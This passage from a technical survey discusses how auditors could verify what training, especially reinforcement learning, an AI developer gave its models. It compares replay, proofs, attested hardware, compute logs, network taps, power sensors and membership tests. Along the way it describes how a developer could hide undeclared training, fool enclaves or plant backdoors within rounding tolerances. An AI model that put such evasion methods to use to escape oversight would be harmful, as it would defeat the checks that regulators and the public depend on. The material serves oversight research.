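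Most of the saving in computation comes from proving only samples of the training run. During training, the developer publishes hashes of the intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices on the network also record hashes of the data that passes between machines, to guard against invented records. Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns that step on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct and match the hashes. The proof imitates the chips' floating-point arithmetic, which is practical because it covers so little of the run. As with replay, the auditor would probably miss a handful of bad steps in a long run.

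The developer also has to store its weights often enough to answer these challenges. Storing the weights from 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 81 TB. Making the training exactly reproducible is a larger burden. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this slows training by 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. *ReplayAudit* measured a much larger slowdown on a model of the same size, so their estimate may not hold for every system.

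The design hasn't been built. Its designers think a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips, and they list 13 open problems for other researchers. The central engineering task is to work out exactly how the numbers in the calculation correspond to the data passing through the network devices. Those devices also can't monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine. A common way of splitting a model across such chips doesn't yet give repeatable results at full speed, and the available settings that make the results repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%.

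The list also includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and reinforcement learning after the initial training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say such gaps can be filled by adding to the design, without rebuilding it. That seems optimistic for reinforcement learning, because the proof would also have to cover graders, simulated environments and text generation, which a proof of ordinary training does not.

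Other researchers are more cautious about relying on these proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that checkers first examine the evidence in isolated facilities, with the proofs as a tentative "plan B" in case they mature.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with the initial training run because they think nothing later can be verified unless that run is. That holds for a claim that a model never received some kind of undeclared training, since the developer could have hidden such training in the starting weights. But it is too strict for a claim that a safety stage took place. A developer could commit to the checkpoint before that stage and prove only what followed, which would be much less work than proving the months of earlier training.

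## Training inside attested hardware: AICert and AFTUNE

Attestation lets an auditor check a training run without repeating it or requiring a mathematical proof. The computer that runs the job measures its own software, and a security chip signs a statement linking the final weights to the code and data used to train them. Checking the signature takes very little computation, but the statement covers only what the hardware measured.

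### From start-up to certificate

AICert, from the startup Mithril Security, is an early open-source example of training inside attested hardware. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented it as a joint project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. AICert relies on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have.

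When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the operating system, and adds the hash to a register in the TPM:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

Software can extend a register in this way but can't set it to an arbitrary value. If someone replaces one component, the register will have a different value, and nothing loaded later can restore the expected one.

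Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the remaining steps. AICert records the hashes of the base model, data and training settings in a second register, runs the fine-tuning, and records the hash of the resulting weights in a third. The TPM then signs all the values. A user of the model can automatically check the signature and check that the start-up values match those of AICert's public software. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the user has to compare the hashes of the data and code by hand because AICert has no list of correct values for them.

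AICert showed that a developer can get such a certificate for fine-tuning on rented GPU machines. The demonstration covered only public data and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited the tool. Mithril Security states in its overview that AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data. The certificate would still be valid if that data contained a backdoor. Aguirre and Millet are therefore less accurate when they suggest that a certificate could confirm the absence of backdoors.

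The TPM also doesn't protect a running job from the machine's operator, so users of AICert have to trust the cloud company. That may be reasonable if the developer rents its machines from an independent company, but not if the developer runs its own data centre. Secure enclaves are meant to solve this problem by keeping the operator out.

### AFTUNE: ordinary GPUs and a small enclave

Enclaves on ordinary processors are widely available but too small and slow to train a language model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that instead runs the training on ordinary GPUs and later checks samples of it in an enclave with 16 GB of memory. The client never sees the weights, so the system suits companies that fine-tune their own secret models for customers.

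AFTUNE divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. In one test, Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, for 128 steps. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, that run has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. During training, the GPUs save and hash the values at the edges of each block: the activations passing up through the layers, the gradients passing back down, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of the block.

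After training, the client picks blocks at random. For each one, the enclave

1. loads the saved weights and optimizer state and checks their hashes;
2. feeds in the saved activations and compares the block's output with the recorded output;
3. feeds in the saved gradients and calculates the weight updates;
4. compares the new weights with the recorded ones.

Neighbouring blocks share their edges, so a provider that falsifies the output of one block also changes the input of the next. The chain begins with the client's data and a hash of the base model. The provider must publish this hash before signing a contract.

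Larger blocks slow the training less and need less storage, but each check takes longer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048 training examples:

| Block size | Added training time | Storage | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

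For a 14-billion-parameter model, the added time was 11% to 28%. All these figures are for a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. With AdamW, which is much more common for language models, the added time in the table's middle row rose from 21% to 33%, and the storage rose to 207 GB.

If the provider skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 87% of the time. Checking those seven blocks would take about six minutes of enclave time, for a training run of 76 seconds. But the checks don't use any GPUs, and several enclaves can share the work.

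An auditor can detect more tampering by targeting the checks. Suppose the provider replaced 10% of the training examples and packed the false ones into as few steps as possible. Random checks of 20% of the blocks would catch this only 36% of the time. Half as many checks, all on the bottom layers where the data enters, would catch it 98% of the time, because they would cover about 13 of the 16 blocks there. In reinforcement learning, the rewards enter at the other end, where the training software calculates the loss from the model's output, so an auditor who suspected false rewards could concentrate on the top layers.

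Small changes to the weights are harder to find. If the provider altered 10% of the parameters at a single step, checking half of all the blocks would catch the change only half the time.

AFTUNE doesn't require bit-exact replay of the sampled blocks, so the enclave has to accept small rounding differences. Jin and colleagues tried to plant backdoors small enough to hide within this tolerance, but the backdoors needed weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. This is reassuring, but the tests seem to cover only changes made all at once, not changes that a provider spreads over hundreds of blocks.

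Jin and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Storage would be a serious problem for reinforcement learning, because AFTUNE saves activations and gradients for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, split into four-layer blocks, has nine block boundaries, and each token has 4,096 activations and 4,096 gradients at each boundary, or about 147 KB in total at two bytes per number. One step with 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens would need about 6 TB, and 100 steps about 600 TB. The provider could save less and recalculate the missing numbers when an auditor asks for them, but those calculations would then have to be repeatable.

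AFTUNE can also check the finished model's answers, which helps verify identity claims. Recording the data needed for these checks made the two language models 4% to 15% slower to respond.

### Confidential computing on the GPUs themselves

Newer GPUs can run a whole job in a protected mode, usually called confidential computing. The processor and GPUs encrypt the data passing between them, and each signs a report on its own state. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a machine with eight B200 chips. Training two models with just over 40 billion parameters took 11% and 13% longer in this mode, or 24% longer with 8-bit arithmetic. Both researchers work for a confidential computing company, but they ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and off.

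Generating text was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but could be 30% to 40% slower with standard software. The slowdown shrank as answers got longer, from 14% at 256 tokens to about 1% at 2,048. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its computation on long rollouts.

These figures are the best argument for hardware. A certificate can cover every step of a run instead of a sample, with less overhead than most of the replay systems and a tiny fraction of the computation a zero-knowledge proof needs. The developer doesn't have to reveal its weights or data. It also doesn't have to make the calculations repeatable, so stale rollouts and weight changes mid-answer aren't a problem. The hardware can produce certificates continuously, without an auditor on site.

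Companies also have commercial reasons to improve the technology. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use protected machines to assure users that nobody can read their requests to an AI system. Regulators could build on the same equipment, although those products run finished models and don't train new ones.

Model size has been the main obstacle to training inside attested hardware. The eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's tests have about 1.5 TB of usable memory in total, which is plenty for Mellum 2, but the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 3.2 TB for its 16-bit weights alone. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* described confidential computing as typically unsuitable for training the largest models.

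The hardware has since improved. NVIDIA now sells the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with 20.7 TB of GPU memory. According to VentureBeat, it is the first rack-sized system to extend confidential computing across all its GPUs, CPUs and the links between them. DeepSeek-V4's weights and a standard optimizer's running averages would take up about 16 TB, so they would just about fit in the rack's GPU memory.

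A large training run uses many racks, though, and protected machines are harder to connect. On the B200 system, protected mode stops GPUs in one machine from sending data directly to GPUs in another. The data has to go through the main processors, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Sending Mellum 2's weights to a machine that generates rollouts would take only a few seconds this way. Training one model across many machines requires far more traffic, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much the training would slow down.

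### Bringing graders and tools into the measurement

A certificate for reinforcement learning would also have to cover the grader. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains what an enclave can establish about a program of this kind. A public program f takes a public input x and a secret s, and returns

r = f(x, s)

The signed report confirms that this exact program received x and returned r. For a grader, x would be the rollout, s the hidden tests or reference answers, and r the reward. The auditor could confirm where the reward came from without seeing the tests. The report should also include a hash of s, or the developer could use different tests for different rollouts.

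The auditor could read the program to confirm that it removes the chain of thought before scoring. If the training software accepted rewards only from this grader, the auditor would have unusually direct evidence for an absence claim. The two machines would need to authenticate each other securely. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a standard method, in which the enclave includes its connection key and a fresh random number in the signed report. The training software can then detect if anyone redirects the rollouts to another grader.

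If the developer keeps its grading code secret, an outsider can't tell from a hash what the code does. Allen and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the secret code and the hardware signs the model's findings. An auditor would then depend on that model to detect subtle mistakes, like the one that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code.

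Environments add many more machines. The system behind *Avalon-M1* creates them on demand in separate containers and removes them when they are idle, so a complete certificate would need a measurement of each new container. The system for training coding models in *LEGO-RL* (2026) packs the software that the tests need into the same image as the task, so one hash could cover most of what determines the reward. But according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), no current enclave design natively combines attestations from a whole chain of machines.

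Outside services are even harder to verify. If another company's online model acts as judge, that company would have to run it in an enclave and supply its own certificates. Ordinary websites won't do this, so the auditor would again have to rely on stored pages.

### Linking the certificates of a branching lineage

Each certificate covers one job, but a deployed model may be the product of dozens. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose attesting every transformation and linking the records, so that a verifier can detect missing or out-of-order stages. They tested a prototype by fine-tuning a search-ranking model and BERT, a small language model from 2018.

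If a model's lineage has branches, the hash of every model that enters a job would have to match an output hash in an earlier certificate, back to random starting weights or a base model that the auditor accepts. The certificate for a merge would list both parents, and the certificate for a distillation would list the student and all its teachers. DeepSeek-V4's post-training would need more than 20 certificates, with two training stages for each specialist. Even a change of number format would need a certificate, because it changes the hash.

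The developer wouldn't have to publish all of this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes storing the data, code, settings and weights in a graph of hashes that ends in a single value. The developer could publish that value as a commitment to the whole lineage.

A complete chain of certificates would be strong evidence that no undeclared training took place between the certified stages, which replaying a sample of steps can't provide. But an uncertified model could still influence training by writing the fine-tuning examples, which the certificate would list as an ordinary dataset. So the auditor would need certificates for model-written data too. Some chains will also stop early at another company's model, as Cognition's would for SWE-2.1.

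### Trust in the chip and its owner

Trusting a certificate requires trusting whoever controls the key that signed it. Gloria Z notes that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify new keys, could produce valid reports about jobs that never ran. A regulator might reasonably trust NVIDIA or Intel not to help a customer cheat. But Google trains its models on chips it designs, so a certificate signed with Google's key would give the regulator little more assurance than a statement from Google.

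Trusting suppliers is a bigger problem for rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that security features inside chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than the other methods it considers, but it lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for these features. Some designs avoid this problem by using separate devices outside the chips.

The owner of the machine is also a threat, because enclaves offer limited protection against someone who can open the case. A developer that trains in its own data centre has that access. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated a cheap physical attack that defeats the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness. Sealed enclosures, cameras or an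 independent data-centre operator would make such an attack riskier to attempt, but the auditor would then have to trust those arrangements too.

A dishonest developer might be able to cheat without attacking the chip. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement may be the most likely failure. If the certificate covers the training program but not a setting that the program reads after it starts, the developer could use that setting to switch to another reward. The operator could also run a second job in another virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the same hardware), and the first job's certificate wouldn't cover it. A small undeclared run, like the outsider's further training of Mellum 2, would easily fit into a developer's spare capacity. However, a complete chain of certificates and an attested server should prevent the developer from putting the resulting weights into the product.

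### What chips could report about computing power

Some proposals would have chips report on their own use without certifying whole jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that count their operations and sign the total, confirm which other chips they are connected to, and report their location. Regulators could use these reports to enforce export controls or to find training runs above a legal threshold. The proposals also include licences that expire after a certain amount of computation, which would disable a chip until a regulator renewed its licence.

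None of these quantities depends much on what a developer rewarded. In the GRPO example, training with the strict grader or the lenient one would take the same number of operations on the same chips in the same building. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss detailed checks of datasets and safety tests, but they list the use of enclaves across many GPUs and machines as an open research question.

Even so, a signed count of operations could expose a developer that claimed far more safety training than that many operations would allow. A count for each stage would also give outsiders the amount of reinforcement learning, a figure that Redwood Research found missing from OpenAI's account of its grading error.

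## Monitoring a data centre: workload logs, network taps and power sensors

Replay, proofs and attestation check only runs the developer has declared, so they can't rule out training in an undeclared job. To support a claim that some training didn't happen, an auditor needs evidence about everything the developer's chips were doing.

The usual approach resembles bookkeeping. Training takes specialised chips, inspectors can count them, and each chip has only so many hours in a day. In any period,

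chips × hours = declared work + idle time + unexplained time

A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its declared work adds up to 30 million and its chips were idle for 2.5 million, then 1.1 million are unexplained, which is equivalent to about 3,300 chips running nonstop for two weeks.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference (running a finished model), among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. According to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see did the work the company claims and that no hidden chips are in use. Lifland argues that nearly any rule on AI development needs both checks, even one that doesn't mention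 computing power, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break it. A company could break a promise about safety training in the same way.

Counting the chips in a data centre is low-tech, but finding out what they were doing is harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify a treaty describes inspectors who visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like the one for nuclear weapons in the START treaty.

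### A log of every job

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all the computing time it uses and regularly publish a summary, so that it can show it has moved computing power away from making models more capable. The database would contain much of what an auditor of training needs, although the proposal isn't designed to check claims about safety training.

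Every entry gives the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who started it | What the company records | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | The jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer's account or key | Model, tokens and usually the text | Whether it feeds into training |
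| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens and usually the text | Whether it feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens and usually the text | The work it monitors |

The company leaves out the text where it has promised not to store it.

Dean and Larsen count reinforcement learning rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. The weight updates would presumably go under research and development, so one reinforcement learning run would appear in two parts of the log. The "feeds into training" field could link the two entries. An auditor could pick rollouts marked as feeding into training and check that each one appears in a declared training record, either as training data or as a discarded attempt.

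However, the research entries have no field for the model. An auditor of post-training would want to add the hashes of the starting and final checkpoints. The auditor could then use the log to trace the model's lineage and spot any checkpoint that no logged workload had produced.

Next, the company converts computing time on its various chips into a common unit, and AI systems and staff sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. A safety training stage that also improved the model's general usefulness could therefore be classed with training it to write better code. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of computing time goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to filters against misuse, 4% to other research and 2% to customer answers that later feed into training.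 The remaining 7% is idle.

These categories don't show how much reinforcement learning a model received, but an auditor with access to the log could work it out.

The company would publish its figures about every two weeks, with a description of the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also pick perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects at random, in proportion to their computing time, and describe them. An outside auditor would verify all this. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear somewhere that carries legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect directors would then check the numbers themselves, since some misreporting could happen without the leadership's knowledge.

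Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* they write that they aren't very confident in any given detail. An error of 6% would be tolerable for their purpose, since they discuss cutting the share of capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but it is much too large to support a claim that a particular model received no undeclared training.

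A company might also divide a large job into small ones to stay below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist think that cloud providers could probably detect this (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). But a developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to detect it.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the accounting idea to states that don't trust each other. Inspectors have to check the declared uses of AI chips and look for undeclared ones. For declared uses, they verify that models and their outputs were produced as claimed. A widely used model must therefore have a declared training history. If a popular model had none, inspectors would know that someone had trained it outside the declared work, even if they didn't know where.

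Three of the six layers are technical. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, network taps could copy the data that passes between them, and sensors could measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each layer in its full form is meant to verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to get past all six. Cheaters will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done, while the layers that rely on people are closest to being ready.

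Inspectors can use power sensors to check whether a data centre has declared all its work. They rerun parts of the declared work on machines they trust, estimate how much computing all of it required, and compare that total with the amount implied by the power readings. To do this, they need to know how efficiently each job should have run, which is an open research problem. A badly written program that was declared honestly can produce the same discrepancy as a hidden job.

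The framework covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. It excludes smaller projects to avoid intruding on ordinary research. This limit is sensible for a treaty about the most powerful models, but it also excludes much of the post-training described so far. For example, JetBrains fine-tuned Mellum 2 on 128 GPUs, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 for two months.

Even the complete training of a leading model may take less computing than many people assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, apparently including post-training. The post calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply notes that, since the statement covers only "most" models, the largest ones could still have used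 more.

### Network taps and a sealed room

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, proposes tracking data as well as computing time. Cankaya expects totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, to reveal little about whether a state is obeying detailed rules. One of the draft's sample rules would require developers to commit to every checkpoint and the training data that led to it. This would come close to the training record an auditor of reinforcement learning needs.

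The design puts a group of AI machines inside a perimeter that data can cross only through monitored cables. At each cable, a glass splitter sends a copy of the light signal to a tap, a very simple device that nobody can reprogram. The tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest listing what the hashes stand for, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.

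The developer needs to know that the inspectors' tap isn't leaking secrets, so a second splitter gives it a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match the tap's hashes. The developer's equipment then resends the tap's hashes as fresh signals, in case the tap has hidden information in the timing or shape of the originals. These measures should also reassure a company that worries about an auditor's devices.

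Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the developer has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers from different suppliers. The developer, the inspectors and a third party each trust a different cluster. Each cluster reassembles the traffic, compares it with the hashes and the manifest, reruns the computation, and checks the result against the agreed rules. Nothing leaves the room unless all the clusters agree. If there is no problem, the inspectors may learn only which hashes passed.

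If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate.

The taps would miss a hidden job whose results stayed inside the perimeter for a while. Cankaya therefore adds two checks. Inspectors can compare the work the machines delivered with what they should have been able to deliver. They can also fill all unused memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at short notice, which leaves no room for an undeclared model. Filling the memory would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the built-in disks.

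Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The complete system is still only a design, and Cankaya says in a later note that this version is already outdated. In that note, Cankaya is more optimistic about zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace the sealed room, and about less invasive ways to capture evidence than taps.

Cankaya argues that random checks deter cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. But AI systems would do some of the screening and would sometimes flag innocent work, and several readers of the draft worried about these false alarms. A state that had broken the rules could dismiss a real detection as another error. Cankaya recognises the problem and leaves much of the solution to negotiators. The problem should be less serious between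 a company and its regulator, because the regulator can ask to see the flagged job and speak to the engineers who ran it.

### Why training is harder to tap

For inference, the perimeter can be as small as a few hundred chips. These chips exchange large amounts of data with each other, but the traffic in and out is mostly short texts, which a network tap can easily handle.

Training spreads one job across many more machines, which must combine their gradients at every step. For Mellum 2, each copy of the model produces about 24 GB of gradients per step, while the text of all the rollouts in a step would average at most about 0.3 GB. Inspectors can draw the perimeter around the whole training cluster, so that the gradients never cross it, or they can tap the fast links inside. Cankaya thinks tapping those links would probably require randomly sampling the light in the cables. Engineers are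 still studying whether splitters work well enough at such speeds.

A perimeter around the whole cluster lets inspectors see what data went in and which weights came out, but they would still have to replay some of the steps to check whether the declared program produced those weights. A reader of the draft objected that exact replay of training requires every software component to be repeatable, and that any update could break this without anyone noticing. The reader accepted Cankaya's reply that common inference software is already largely repeatable, but still considered training much harder. The slowdowns that *ReplayAudit* measured partly support the objection.

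During reinforcement learning, developers often run graders on separate machines, as JetBrains did for Mellum 2, so the rollouts have to travel to them over the network. A tap on that link would commit the developer to a record of exactly what the graders received. An auditor could later open a random sample and check whether it included the chain of thought, which measurements of computing or power use would not reveal.

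### Watching the current

Power sensors are simpler than taps because they sit outside the computer and don't read its data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current into a GPU shows what kind of work the GPU is doing. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training or running inference, using a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire around the power cable that picks up changes in the current.

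The experiment treated idling and inference as declared, permitted activities and training as prohibited. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, and the model flagged any stretch of current that looked different. Inspectors would therefore not need examples of prohibited training, which a cheater would be unlikely to provide.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, Kimpson hid 188 training episodes among periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

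These are very good results for such a simple sensor, but false alarms could still be a problem in a large data centre. At the measured rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 an hour. The false alarm rate is estimated from a single alarm, however, so it is very uncertain. Inspectors could also respond only to simultaneous alarms from many neighbouring GPUs, which would work for a large training run but could miss one on a handful of chips.

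The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, which nobody could overlook. But if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Inspectors could guard against this by running a known training job afterwards and checking that it sets off the alarm.

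If a company is allowed to train models, the recording of permitted work would have to include training. The sensor would then have to distinguish declared training runs from undeclared ones, which Kimpson did not attempt. Changing the dataset or reward might barely affect the current. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sensors could be used to enforce a ban on training than that they could be used to check what a company trained its models to do.

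### Reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

A model does the same calculations when it writes a rollout as when it answers a customer. About four fifths of the computing for INTELLECT-2 would therefore produce power readings like those of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that limiting traffic between servers would also do little to restrict reinforcement learning, since so much of it is inference.

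This weakens any rule that treats training and inference as separate activities. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that the effects of a large increase in inference depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models. An outsider who knows only the total amount of inference can't tell how it is being used.

Network taps could provide some clues that reinforcement learning is under way, because the machines that generate rollouts repeatedly receive new weights, whereas a machine that serves customers can use the same weights for weeks. If inspectors allow the machines to run only models on an approved list, each new version of the weights would break the rule.

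But if the model stays the same while it generates the rollouts, auditors can't tell from the computation what the rollouts are for. A company might use the same set of answers to evaluate a model, to look for bugs or to fine-tune its successor. The "feeds into training" field in Dean and Larsen's log addresses this question, but for future uses it only records what the company intends. Auditors would have to trace the stored text to wherever the company later used it.

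Small training runs are the other difficulty. The table shows how much work could go undetected under each method at a company with 100,000 chips.

| Evidence | Share it could leave unexplained | Equivalent number of chips running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Compute log with stronger measures | About 6% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 random checks of tapped work, all clean | Up to 0.3%, with 95% confidence | 300 |
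| 10,000 such checks, all clean | Up to 0.03%, with 95% confidence | 30 |

The last two rows assume that the checks cover all computing time evenly. Eleven projects the size of INTELLECT-3 could run at the same time within the margin of the compute log. JetBrains' fine-tuning of Mellum 2 would fit into the margin that remains after 1,000 clean checks, and an outsider's retraining of the same model on four GPUs would fit into all three margins. The descriptions of 30 random projects wouldn't help much either. If non-capabilities research took up 4% of the company's computing time and the company listed a one-day run on 128 chips under that heading, the run would have about a 7% chance of being among the 30.

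More checks would reduce the amount of training that could go undetected, but probably never enough to rule out a run on a few chips for an afternoon. It may be more practical to ensure that the company's servers accept only weights from a declared run, as with a chain of certificates. However, a hidden model could still write training examples for a later run.

Monitoring a data centre doesn't cover chips at sites the inspectors don't know about. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, aims for each country to be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are at sites it can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If a country had a million chips, the other 1.5% would be 15,000, about 30 times as many as Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3. That might be too few to compete in building the largest models but would be plenty for post-training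 one. Monitoring also can't reveal training that took place before the equipment was installed.

### Inference first, or training too?

Some researchers want inspectors to begin by verifying only inference, which means confirming that the monitored chips do nothing except run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, sees growing interest in the idea and cites the AI 2040 plan, which would verify inference first and training later.

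The main argument for this order is that inference is easier to check. Checking it requires smaller perimeters, its software is easier to repeat exactly, and proofs such as FlashProve already work for single answers. The rule would also be simple. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference.

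Inference verification could also make a pause in training less disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools aren't ready. With working tools, the data centres could go back to serving customers. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that its plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

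In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models (inference). Ansari found that 15 could build on technology that companies already sell, but rated none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

Lui sees some value in inference-only verification but warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on it. Verifying training is harder, but it would allow some training to continue within agreed limits. A government that could verify only inference would have to choose between banning training and leaving it unchecked. Reinforcement learning makes that choice more awkward, since most of its computation would pass as inference.

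Verifying inference first seems reasonable for a treaty that pauses training, because it could bring useful results sooner. It would be much less useful to a regulator who wants to know what reinforcement learning a company gave its latest model, since that company is still training and is allowed to. Replies under Cankaya's draft suggest verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Those audits would have to detect the effects of training that the auditors may know nothing about.

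## Traces that reinforcement learning leaves in the finished model

An auditor with no training records, certificates or sensors may still have the finished model, or at least a way to send it questions. Researchers have tried to infer how a model was trained by looking for markers planted in the data, hidden objectives, patterns in the weights and signs that the developer used particular prompts. Some of these tests need little cooperation from the developer, so they could in principle reveal undeclared training.

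### Why tests for memorised text fail

A membership test estimates whether a developer trained a model on a particular example. Most such tests rely on memorisation. After supervised fine-tuning, a model assigns higher probability to the answers it trained on than to similar text outside its training data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't train the model on fixed answers. An auditor may have a problem from the training set but doesn't have the many answers the model wrote to it during training, and training didn't teach the model to predict the problem's wording.

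Liu and colleagues tried 13 variants of the usual tests for whether a prompt was used in training on models trained with reinforcement learning. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen training prompt higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The tests scored between 0.50 and 0.65, even when applied to answers the trained model had written.

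### Comparing answers before and after training

Liu and colleagues' own method, DIBA, looks for changes in behaviour. The auditor takes a prompt and generates eight answers with the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and eight with the finished model. DIBA then measures how much the share of correct answers rose and how far the probabilities of the individual tokens moved. For each token in the finished model's answers, the movement is

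d = q − ln q − 1

where q is the token's old probability divided by its new one. If the probability rose from 20% to 40%, q is 0.5 and d is about 0.19. If the probability stayed the same, d is zero. A classifier combines these measurements with two related ones, after learning from prompts whose status the auditor already knows.

The auditor needs the token probabilities of both models, a way to check answers and, for the best results, known examples of used and unused prompts from the same source. An outsider could realistically get these for an open model with a public base, but would rarely have all of them for a closed one.

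| Model size and algorithm | AUC | Training prompts detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.713 | 7.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, DAPO | 0.835 | 15.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.749 | 8.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, DAPO | 0.819 | 10.7% |

DAPO is the variant of GRPO that discards prompts whose answers all get the same reward.

Although low, the detection rates are more useful for a whole dataset than for a single prompt. If a developer trained on 500 prompts and DIBA detected 8.4% of them, the auditor would expect about 42 hits, compared with fewer than one among 500 unused prompts. To make this comparison fair, the owner of a prompt collection could withhold a random half of it before sharing the rest. The auditor could then conclude with some confidence that the developer had trained on the shared half, but could not tell which prompts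 it had used.

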